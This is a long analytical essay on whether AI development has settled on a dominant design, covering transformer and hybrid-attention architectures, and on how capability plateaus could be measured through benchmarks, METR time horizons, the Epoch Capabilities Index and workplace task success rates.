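The weight wᵢ is large when the query of token t matches the key of token i. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. The model must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache).

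Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, sorted 138 models by type of attention, starting with GPT-2 from 2019. All but one contain attention layers. The exception is xLSTM 7B, a recurrent model. Splitting the 93 models of 2026 by release date shows which features are stable and which are spreading:

| Feature | January–June 2026 (45 models) | July–23 November 2026 (48 models) |
|---|---|---|
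| Attention in at least some layers | 45 (100%) | 48 (100%) |
| Shared or compressed keys and values | 45 (100%) | 47 (98%) |
| Mixture of experts | 33 (73%) | 38 (79%) |
| Linear-attention or state-space layers beside attention | 8 (18%) | 16 (33%) |
| Attention only to earlier tokens that the model selects | 6 (13%) | 13 (27%) |
| Some layers run more than once per token | 0 | 4 (8%) |

Attention easily passes the majority test, but the fourth row complicates the answer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses attention in 12 layers and Mamba-2, a state-space design that does the same job with a fixed-size memory, in 48. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses ordinary attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The industry has settled on the transformer if the term covers any model containing attention. If it covers only models in which attention does most of the mixing between tokens, a third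 of the newest models don't qualify, up from less than a fifth in the first half of the year.

Part of that rise comes from several later models that reuse another developer's architecture, such as Nous Research's version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Without such reuse, the share of hybrids rises from 18% to 28%. The share also depends on what counts as a hybrid. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls hybrids "a mainstream design choice", but one of its two examples is OLMo 3, whose layers all use attention, though some look back over a shorter stretch of text. If models of that kind count, 77 of Raschka's 138 models are hybrids (56%), compared with 31 (22%) if only models that mix attention with something else count.

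Companies have switched in both directions between standard attention and hybrids, which use linear attention in some layers. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling 2.0, a family of models from China's Ant Group that used standard attention throughout and reached a trillion parameters. Four months later, Ling 2.5 used linear attention in 70 of its 80 layers. Zhipu, another Chinese company, used linear attention in 34 of the 45 layers of its GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026, then left it out of the much larger GLM-5.4 in November. This switching suggests that developers have not agreed on whether hybrids are better.

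### The smaller parts

The parts inside the transformer converged in early 2023, when Meta released Llama and many other developers copied its combination of components. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds GPT-2 and the models of 2024 and 2025 surprisingly similar in structure and describes the changes between them as minor refinements.

*Normalization* rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep training stable. Nearly all developers use RMSNorm, a version that takes little compute, though some now apply it both before and after each step instead of only before.

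*Position encoding* gives the model the order of the tokens, which matching queries with keys leaves out. The usual method, rotary encoding, rotates the query of token t by an angle tθ and the key of token i by iθ, so the match between them depends on the distance between the tokens, t − i. Rotary encoding was nearly universal by 2024 but has since become less common. Kimi K3 and the Korean model Solar Open 2 use no position encoding at all. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, learns a separate adjustment for each distance. Many other models use rotary encoding only in layers that use only recent tokens. Position encoding converged for a while and then diversified again, like the motorcycle designs in the 1999 study.

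*Shared keys and values* shrink the KV cache. A transformer runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. IBM's Granite 4.1 has 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts the cache to a quarter of the size. DeepSeek's alternative, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values into shorter lists. Nearly every new open model since about 2024 has used one or the other, so this feature cannot pass a four-year test before 2028.

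The memory savings are large. Each token adds about 248 kilobytes to the cache of MiniMax M2.7, which has 62 layers of grouped-query attention. It adds 69 kilobytes in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which has 61 layers of latent attention, and 27 in Kimi K3, which has about 50% more layers than K2.6 but uses linear attention in most of them. A million-token text would fill about 250 gigabytes in M2.7 and 27 in K3. Raschka (2026) said in a conference talk that shrinking the cache was the main theme across more than fifty recent models, partly because reasoning models need longer texts. A change in training has therefore created pressure to change the core component, two levels away in the hierarchy.

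*Mixture of experts* replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion for any one token, because the router picks 16 of 896 experts. The method spread through open models from the start of 2024. By 2026, every model in the gallery with more than 33 billion parameters used it. Large models have settled on the method but not on its details, such as the number of experts, which ranges from 32 to 896.

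These choices may matter less for performance than their popularity suggests. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compared models of 8 to 20 layers with and without two popular changes to attention. Both changes reduced prediction error, but by less as training runs grew, while the benefit to stability remained. If that holds at full size, developers probably settle on such parts because they make expensive training runs less likely to fail. Agreement on these parts would then be weak evidence of how close the whole design is to its limit.

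Testing a rival part fairly is also hard. Wang and colleagues compare designs at five compute budgets, because a design that wins in small runs may lose in larger ones. In one of their experiments, a training setting ranked eighth before the final stage of a run and first at the end. A new architecture can easily lose because nobody has tuned its settings as carefully as the standard one's. The companies that have done the most tuning rarely publish their failures, so outsiders cannot tell which alternatives they tried and dropped.

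### Training and products

The order of training stages has been stable since 2022, with reinforcement learning after pretraining. At first, human preferences supplied most of the rewards. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, automatic checks on mathematics and code have supplied many of them, and performance on such tasks has jumped. Much of the effort that once went into architecture now seems to go into this training process. Within five months of 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, which share the same text architecture and differ mainly in their training. According to the gallery, most of the gains of VibeThinker-3B, a small model, also came from its later training stages.

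Showing convergence at this level would require counting the new models that have a reinforcement-learning stage with automatic rewards, and measuring the share of training compute that stage uses. Few developers publish that share. The methods within the stage are still changing quickly, so only the sequence of stages looks settled.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) identifies GPT-3 (June 2020), ChatGPT (November 2022) and o1 as the turning points of the current era. The choice of dates is a matter of judgement, and two of the paper's three authors work for the same company, Ekta. All three systems were transformers, so counting architectures alone would have missed all three turning points.

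The chat window became the standard form for AI products within months of ChatGPT's release. Agents are at an earlier stage. Most can run code, search the web and edit files, but companies sell them as coding tools, browser assistants or features of office software, and charge for them in different ways. The way agents connect to outside tools is converging faster. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a model to call other software, received about 37,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in its first eight months. Endorsements measure interest rather than use, but they suggest a shared interface is emerging while the agents and tools it connects still vary.

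### What the market shows

The industry models predict that once a design settles, firms will leave the industry, competition will shift to price and quality, and production equipment will become specialized. The signs for AI are mixed.

Bong Kang-ho found no wave of firms leaving the AI industry when he applied Abernathy and Utterback's three states to it in *AI 산업의 발전 단계에 대한 진단과 함의* (2026, "A diagnosis of the AI industry's stage of development and its implications"), a report for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRI). Venture investment in AI rose from $8.3 billion in 2012 to $258.7 billion in 2025, and over three-quarters of the 2025 deals were early-stage. The average early-stage deal was $11.8 million, far too little to train a leading model, so most of these entrants probably build products on other companies' models. Judging by the forty or so developers in the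 gallery, new model makers are also still entering. But at least nine of the gallery's 93 models reuse another developer's architecture, and one would expect firms to enter by copying once a design has settled.

Competition may be turning to cost and reliability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored between 1,481 and 1,503. A year earlier, the top four models had spanned about 97 points. If the ratings work like chess ratings, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

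1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. A gap of 97 points means that users prefer the better model 64% of the time, and a gap of 22 means 53%. Stanford HAI concludes that competitive pressure is moving toward cost, reliability and performance in particular professions.

The ratings don't fully support this conclusion. Rival companies' models can get similar ratings because they all use the same design, because the companies spend similar amounts, or because everyday questions no longer distinguish between strong models. In the same market, Bong saw companies still racing to release more capable models every few months, with no clear shift to competing on price. Both descriptions could be right if price matters most for routine work and capability for hard work.

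Specialized hardware is the clearest sign of settling, but it favors a family of designs that includes the transformer and some of its rivals. Training and running transformers consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and chipmakers have optimized AI chips for that. Bong also says that the fast memory attached to these chips, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate, limits what models can do in practice. Any rival has to run well on this hardware. Linear attention does, because it also consists of grid multiplications, and scarce memory even gives it an advantage because it needs a smaller KV cache.

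Overall, Bong judges that AI is late in the fluid state and beginning to enter the transitional one. He notes that most patents cover new products rather than cheaper ways of making them, and that companies spend heavily on research. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, or 91% of its estimated revenue. He takes this as a sign that companies are still searching for the best design.

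That inference is weak, because a company scaling up a design it had already chosen would also spend heavily on computing. Improvements to training are often trade secrets, so patents would miss much of the process innovation. His evidence on architecture agrees with the gallery. His strongest candidate for a dominant design is the combination of transformers, large-scale pretraining and scaling laws (which relate a model's error to its size, data and compute). He expects it could settle within two or three years if revenue, standards and infrastructure stabilize, with different products built on it, as sedans, trucks and SUVs were built around the gasoline engine. The fluidity he describes is mostly in the product market.

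In *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferràs-Hernández, Nylund and Brem (2023) combine theories of industry and management to predict that a dominant design will depend on business models as much as on technology, and that the winning business model will include selling AI as a service. The main American companies do sell access to models running on their own or rented machines. Customers can instead run open-weight models themselves, although many use those through a hosting company too.

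If they are right, the service could settle while the architecture remained open to change. A car maker that changes its engine must retool factories and retrain mechanics, but a company that sells answers over the internet can quickly replace attention with another mechanism, and its customers may notice only changes in price and quality. The forces that kept gasoline engines in cars for a century would then be weaker in AI, and a dominant business model would be poor evidence that the transformer will last.

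### Designs that could replace the transformer

Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has told students he would bet on another architecture bringing as large a gain as the transformer brought over recurrent networks. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a personal blog essay, collects reasons to agree. One is a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Dubach calls this and similar results a proven ceiling, but they concern the worst-case computation for an operation or particular kinds of error, and they don't limit what a model can achieve. Developers have already found ways around the growth in computation.

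**Linear attention and state-space layers.** Suppose the weight on each earlier value is just the match between query and key, without the rescaling that makes the weights sum to 1. Then the sum can be rearranged:

output = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q = S q

The bracket, S, is a grid of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The model updates S with each new token and can then discard that token's key and value, so memory use stays constant as the text gets longer. Total computation grows in proportion to the length.

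The drawback is interference. Thousands of tokens share one grid, so the model loses exact details. DeltaNet, the method behind the hybrids from Alibaba and Moonshot, reduces the problem by checking what the grid already holds before writing to it:

new S = S + b (v − S k) kᵀ

S k is the value the grid currently returns for the key k, and b sets how strongly to correct it. If b is 1 and k has length 1, the new grid returns exactly v for k. Mamba's state-space layers also maintain a fixed-size summary and use the current token to decide how much of it to keep. Some interference always remains, so developers keep ordinary attention in about one of every four to eight layers for exact recall. Dubach cites a proof by Alman and Yu that, for some tasks, no method that uses less compute than full attention can match it. This also favors mixing attention with other layers over replacing it entirely.

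These hybrids have gone furthest of all the challengers. Kimi K3, a hybrid from July 2026, is the largest design in the gallery, and Alibaba moved its main Qwen series to a hybrid in February. A smaller group of models instead runs some layers more than once. GLM-5.4 passes each token through its 28 middle layers twice, so it does 106 layers of computation with the parameters of 78. Three smaller models in the 2026 gallery loop in a similar way.

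**Diffusion language models** replace token-by-token generation but usually still use a transformer. The model starts with a row of blanks, guesses all of them at once, keeps the most probable guesses and repeats until no blanks remain. A 500-token answer might take 50 passes instead of 500. The model can also use words on both sides of a gap, which helps with tasks such as reciting a poem backwards. According to Dubach, LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, matched Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, and Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion produced 1,479 tokens a second.

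Matching an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is far from competing at the frontier, and none of Raschka's 138 models generates text by diffusion. One obstacle is that reinforcement learning requires the probability the model assigned to each answer, which a next-token model provides directly and a diffusion model does not. Some products do use diffusion as a component. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, for example, includes a small diffusion module that drafts several tokens at once for the main model to accept or reject.

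**Learning after deployment.** A released model's parameters normally stay fixed. The model can use text a person gives it, and an agent can keep notes in files, but neither changes its parameters. Training on new material tends to damage older skills (catastrophic forgetting), and a model that learned from each user would need a separate set of parameter changes for each.

DeltaNet already does a little of this. Its update is one step of the standard method for training networks, applied to the error (v − S k), so the model learns a small table while it reads and loses it when the conversation ends. In late 2024, Google researchers went further with Titans, in which a small network inside the model keeps training while the model reads. In 2025 the coding company Cursor described using users' reactions to retrain the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and releasing a new version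 every couple of hours. In that case the company does the learning after deployment, for all users at once. Developers still deliver most improvements to general-purpose models as new releases, so this challenger is the furthest from replacing current practice.

### Whether the field is using up its ideas

A new design can't challenge the dominant one unless researchers work on it. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, they argue that each winning design draws researchers in so completely that it uses up the variety of ideas its successor would come from.

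The first part of their evidence is about what researchers write about. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each paper, counted how many papers used each keyword each year, and calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 if every keyword is equally common. With four keywords in 1, 1, 1 and 5 papers, it is 0.375. The measured coefficient was flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

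The narrowing is probably real. A growing field repeats its keywords more often, which could raise the figure without any change in researchers' interests, but the figure stayed flat between 1990 and 2017 while computer science grew enormously. Chatbots that make abstracts sound alike can't explain the rise either, because it began five years before ChatGPT. However, the narrowing is in computer science as a whole, and AI's share of the field's papers rose from 40% to more than 55% over the same period. The figure therefore doesn't show whether AI researchers themselves now explore fewer ideas.

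They also found that 53.81% of the 918,862 switches researchers made between AI, systems and theory were into AI. If as many switches had been out of AI as into it, those into AI could have made up at most 50% of the total, so there was a net flow into AI. But as many as 46% of the switches could have been out of AI. Although they call the typical mover mid-career, by their own definition of academic age the researchers most likely to switch had published their first paper about 32 years earlier.

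The claim about exhaustion rests on counting nouns. Each distinct noun in a title or abstract counts as one idea. A noun is stable in a year if it appears in at least ten papers both that year and the next, new when it first becomes stable, and dead after three years without being stable. The number of living nouns rose along an S-curve after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, and again after the transformer. Both times, the number later fell below the ceiling of the fitted curve, slightly after AlexNet and steeply after the transformer. Since 2022 it has begun to bend down even sooner.

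Nouns are a poor measure of ideas in this case. "Attention" and "transformer" were both common words long before 2017, so the most important idea in the data would not count as a new noun. Product names do count, and when researchers stop mentioning an old model, its name disappears from the data even if every later model uses its methods. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with noun phrases and got the same pattern. But their phrases include only the words to the left of a noun, so "mixture of experts" and "chain of thought" are still split into already familiar words.

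The curve-fitting is a more serious problem. The formula has six adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted it separately to each period. The period from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly values, and a formula that flexible can follow almost any six points, so a good fit is no evidence that the number of ideas has a ceiling. The claim that exhaustion gets steeper is based on comparing only two or three such fits.

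The recent downturn could also come from missing data. The database snapshot dates from December 2025, and a noun counts as stable in 2024 only if it appears in ten papers from 2025. Databases take months to index a year's papers, so the last point would probably look low even without a real decline. Lu and colleagues say too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a definite conclusion.

A similar rise and fall appeared in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging molecules, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from something peculiar to the AI industry. But this result relies on the same noun counts and has the same weaknesses. The field's later history is also evidence against the idea that a winning method uses up the material for the next one. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program from Google DeepMind, brought many dormant nouns back into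 use by reopening old problems. It came out of AI research, so structural biologists' own vocabulary would have given no warning of it.

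## Choosing a measure that can show a plateau

Counting how many new models contain attention helps show whether AI has settled into a dominant design, but a plateau is a claim about performance. Most familiar scales flatten even when performance keeps improving, so testing for a plateau requires one that doesn't.

### Why test scores flatten

Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly one unit every year, and its chance of answering a question correctly is

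p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic curve again, with ability in place of time. Take an easy test, whose questions all have difficulty 2, and a hard test, whose questions all have difficulty 6. A model that starts with an ability of 0 would get these average scores:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
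| Hard test | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

On the easy test, the yearly gain grows to 23 points and then shrinks to less than one. Anyone who had only that test would see an S-curve and a plateau from about year 6, even though ability rose at the same pace throughout. Faster progress would make the score flatten sooner.

Chance also hides real differences between models that score near the top. On a 200-question test, it typically moves a score near 95% by about 1.5 points, so one run cannot reliably separate the year 5 model from the year 6 model. Answer keys contain mistakes too. If 3% of the key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 97% and stay there.

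Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a test can compare models only while they score in the middle of its range, and that models now pass through that range too quickly for one test to reveal a long-run trend. A flat score is informative when it is well below the maximum. If models stayed at 60% on a sound test for two years while companies kept spending more, the test's maximum score could not explain the flat results.

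### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale of human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits this curve to the results:

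log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

With t in minutes, α = 4.74 and β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 4 hours and the 80% horizon is 48 minutes. An agent with the same 50% horizon but β = 0.4 would have an 80% horizon of only 22 minutes. So two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability.

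The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents usually work several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

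Nothing in the formula limits t, so the measure has no built-in maximum, but equal increases in log₂ t don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, replacing the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model family improving at a steady pace would cross the flat stretch quickly and then seem to slow down. They warn that the curve could have more flat or steep stretches at longer task lengths. However, when they plotted the AIs' estimated abilities directly, they got almost the same chart as METR's, so the irregularity has distorted some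 individual readings more than the overall trend.

The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times from human attempts and relied on an expert's value. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the chart with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the recalculation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

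Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI deals with the ceiling on test scores by linking many tests together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method that school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, the expected score of a model on a test is

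score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

In the table above, the models of years 3 to 5 get intermediate scores on both tests, so the software can calculate that the hard test is four units harder than the easy one. It can then place the year 8 model on the scale, even though the easy test could not distinguish it from the year 7 model. When models reach the top of the hard test too, a third test can extend the scale, as long as some models take both the hard test and the third.

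The units of the scale are arbitrary, since doubling every C and D and halving every a changes no predicted score. The scale could also report e^C instead of C, with the formula rewritten to match, and fit the test results exactly as well. This second choice matters more for judging a plateau. A model family that gained the same number of points each year on the first scale would grow exponentially on the second. A complete halt would be visible on both, but a mild slowdown in C could be an acceleration in e^C. It makes sense to ask whether the ECI has kept to its own past trend, but "half as much progress as last year" is meaningful only relative to a particular scale.

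The index also depends on which tests go into it. Reinforcement learning and cheap benchmarks both need answers that can be checked automatically, so companies can train directly on the kinds of task in benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured after the first reasoning models may not extend to work that is harder to verify. This bias could hide a plateau, because the index could keep rising after untested abilities stopped improving.

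### Log-perplexity

For pretraining there is a more direct measure, the average error in predicting unseen text:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model reads "The cat sat down" as four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.2. The natural logarithms are −2.30, −3.91, −1.39 and −1.61, which add up to −9.21. Dividing by −4 gives a log-perplexity of 2.30. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 10, which means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A better model might give probabilities of 0.1, 0.04, 0.5 and 0.4, for a log-perplexity of 1.78 and a perplexity of about 6.

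Scores are comparable only on the same text, split into the same tokens. If another model splits the sentence into five tokens and gives the whole sentence the same probability, its sum is still −9.21, but dividing by 5 and dropping the minus sign gives 1.84, a much better score for equally good predictions. The measure also has a floor, because even an ideal model couldn't be certain of the next word in most sentences. Nobody knows exactly where that floor is, but the curve must flatten close to it, just as a test score does near 100%.

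It is also hard to tell from a fall of 0.1 in log-perplexity what new things a model can do. Most of the gains from reinforcement learning would not show up either, because it rewards successful answers rather than accurate prediction of text. A flat log-perplexity curve could be evidence of a plateau in pretraining, but the finished models might still be improving.

### When the hard tasks run out

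Time horizons nearly produced a false plateau in 2026. The longest tasks in METR's set took people about 30 hours, and there were few of them. In January METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the new tasks soon proved too short for the next model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

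The curve's 50% point is estimated from the tasks on which an agent starts to fail, so the estimate is unreliable when the agent fails on almost nothing. If an agent solves every task except three that contain errors making them impossible, a far better agent will get the same results. Any formula will then give both agents the same horizon, and a chart of successive models will go flat. Shortly before that point, the estimates can also jump upwards, because a little luck on two or three long tasks may add many hours. An observer who sees a flat line should therefore check the remaining failures. The plateau is more likely to be real if agents still fail on many tasks without errors.

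METR responded by adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, as well as open-ended tasks that no program can score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the longer tasks, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier limit near 16 hours therefore came from the old task set.

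Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none good enough to use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", though, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. There are few such tasks, and the grades rank models but don't measure the distance between them. These results can show that judgment is improving, but can hardly show whether the improvement is speeding up or slowing down.

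The longer tasks also have a drawback, because most of their human times are now estimates. If the estimators overshoot by a further 10% each time the true length doubles, every real doubling of the horizon looks like a 2.2-fold rise, and the trend seems about 14% faster than it is. If they undershoot by a growing margin instead, steady progress looks slower than it is. The update is therefore good evidence that progress on checkable tasks has not plateaued, but weaker evidence about the exact pace.

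In July, METR had proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which needs no estimate of how long each task takes. It is the budget at which people and an AI agent would make equal progress on a problem. Unlike the pass-or-fail scoring behind time horizons, it counts partial progress, and it includes the cost of computing. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two frequent contributors told METR how much work their improvements had taken, which implied a labor cost of very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR rechecked their final programs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real ones. This measure will also stop working once agents beat people at every budget, because there will be no budget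 at which their progress is equal.

### Task lengths at work

All the tasks in METR's old set had clear instructions and an automatic check, but most real work has neither. To estimate how much that matters, the author and investor Ramez Naam compares benchmark extrapolations with figures from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (21 November 2026). At 80% success, he puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations for matching models are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, are more than 110 times his estimates.

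Naam calculated the nine hours and six hours by converting the models' ECI scores into METR horizons, rather than taking them from METR's measurements, so they combine the uncertainties of both scales. The result also depends on the choice of model. For the most advanced model of 1 September 2026, the same conversion gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. This horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in METR's old set, which could no longer measure reliably at that length.

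Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project might finish the same task in a fraction of the time, so a two-hour task inside OpenAI is probably harder than a two-hour task in METR's set. METR has long warned that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

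The rest of the gap is probably a real weakness of the models. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. According to Faisal, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

Naam lists three objections from critics: that the ECI may be the wrong yardstick, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some workplace tasks may be impossible. The objection to the ECI is sound for the exact ratios, but errors of the size METR and ErnestScribbler found, about a factor of two, would still leave a large gap. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic is far ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found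 most informative.

Impossible tasks could lower the 80% horizon considerably. If 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, the 80% horizon would be zero however good the agent was.

OpenAI's published success rates make it possible to estimate the size of this effect, and to check the trend. They come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes them. The lower half of this table is a rough calculation that places each group of tasks at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's kind of curve through the two points:

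| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result at 80% agrees with Naam's figure. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, correcting for them would raise the result to about half an hour, so impossible tasks may account for perhaps a factor of two.

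The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. So Naam has a good case that reliable autonomy at work is advancing more slowly than the benchmark charts suggest, but the same data show no plateau at 50%. The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% ones, because they are far shorter than any task in the table.

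A large gap is also compatible with an unchanged trend. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so at METR's current pace real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half and improve just as fast. A widening gap would mean slower improvement on real work, and Naam finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June. But that is only four or five months, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the year. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would raise the success rate, or given the agents harder tasks of the same length, which would lower it. OpenAI could separate these effects by testing each new model on the same sample of real assignments.

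## Fitting a trend and testing it on new models

Time horizons and the ECI have no built-in maximum, so if AI were approaching a limit, the curve of new records on both should eventually bend. Planners could try to find the limit earlier by fitting a curve to the records so far and reading off where it flattens. In February 2026, three researchers did this with METR's data and concluded that the bend had already come. Models released in the following months scored far above their curve.

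### What early data can reveal about a ceiling

Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve, which papers on AI often call a sigmoid. Write E for the pure exponential that the curve resembles at the start. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

y = E × (1 − y/L)

where y is the horizon now and L is its ceiling. Models that have reached 10% of the ceiling are therefore 10% below the exponential. The inflection point comes when E equals L. At 10% of the ceiling, E is a ninth of L, so it has log₂ 9, or about 3.2, doublings to go. With a doubling time of four months, roughly the recent pace, the inflection point is about 13 months away.

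This table repeats the calculation for other positions on the curve:

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential now | Months to the inflection point | Shortfall six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 27 | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 17 | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 13 | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 8 | 41% |
| 33% | 33% | 4 | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 74% |

A shortfall of 10% is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. In a March 2026 note on its own methods, METR said the confidence interval for a single model often extends a factor of two in both directions. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours. An error of a factor of two can hide any shortfall up to 50%, and the shortfall reaches 50% only at the inflection point.

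Combining many models helps, but slowly. If each estimate had an independent error of that size, detecting the shortfall would take more than forty models near the 10% mark. The real number is smaller because all the models take the same tasks and so share part of the error, but only a few models a year set a new record.

Choices in the analysis can also change the shape of the trend. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The correction changed the end of the curve more than a ceiling at ten times current performance would. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%.

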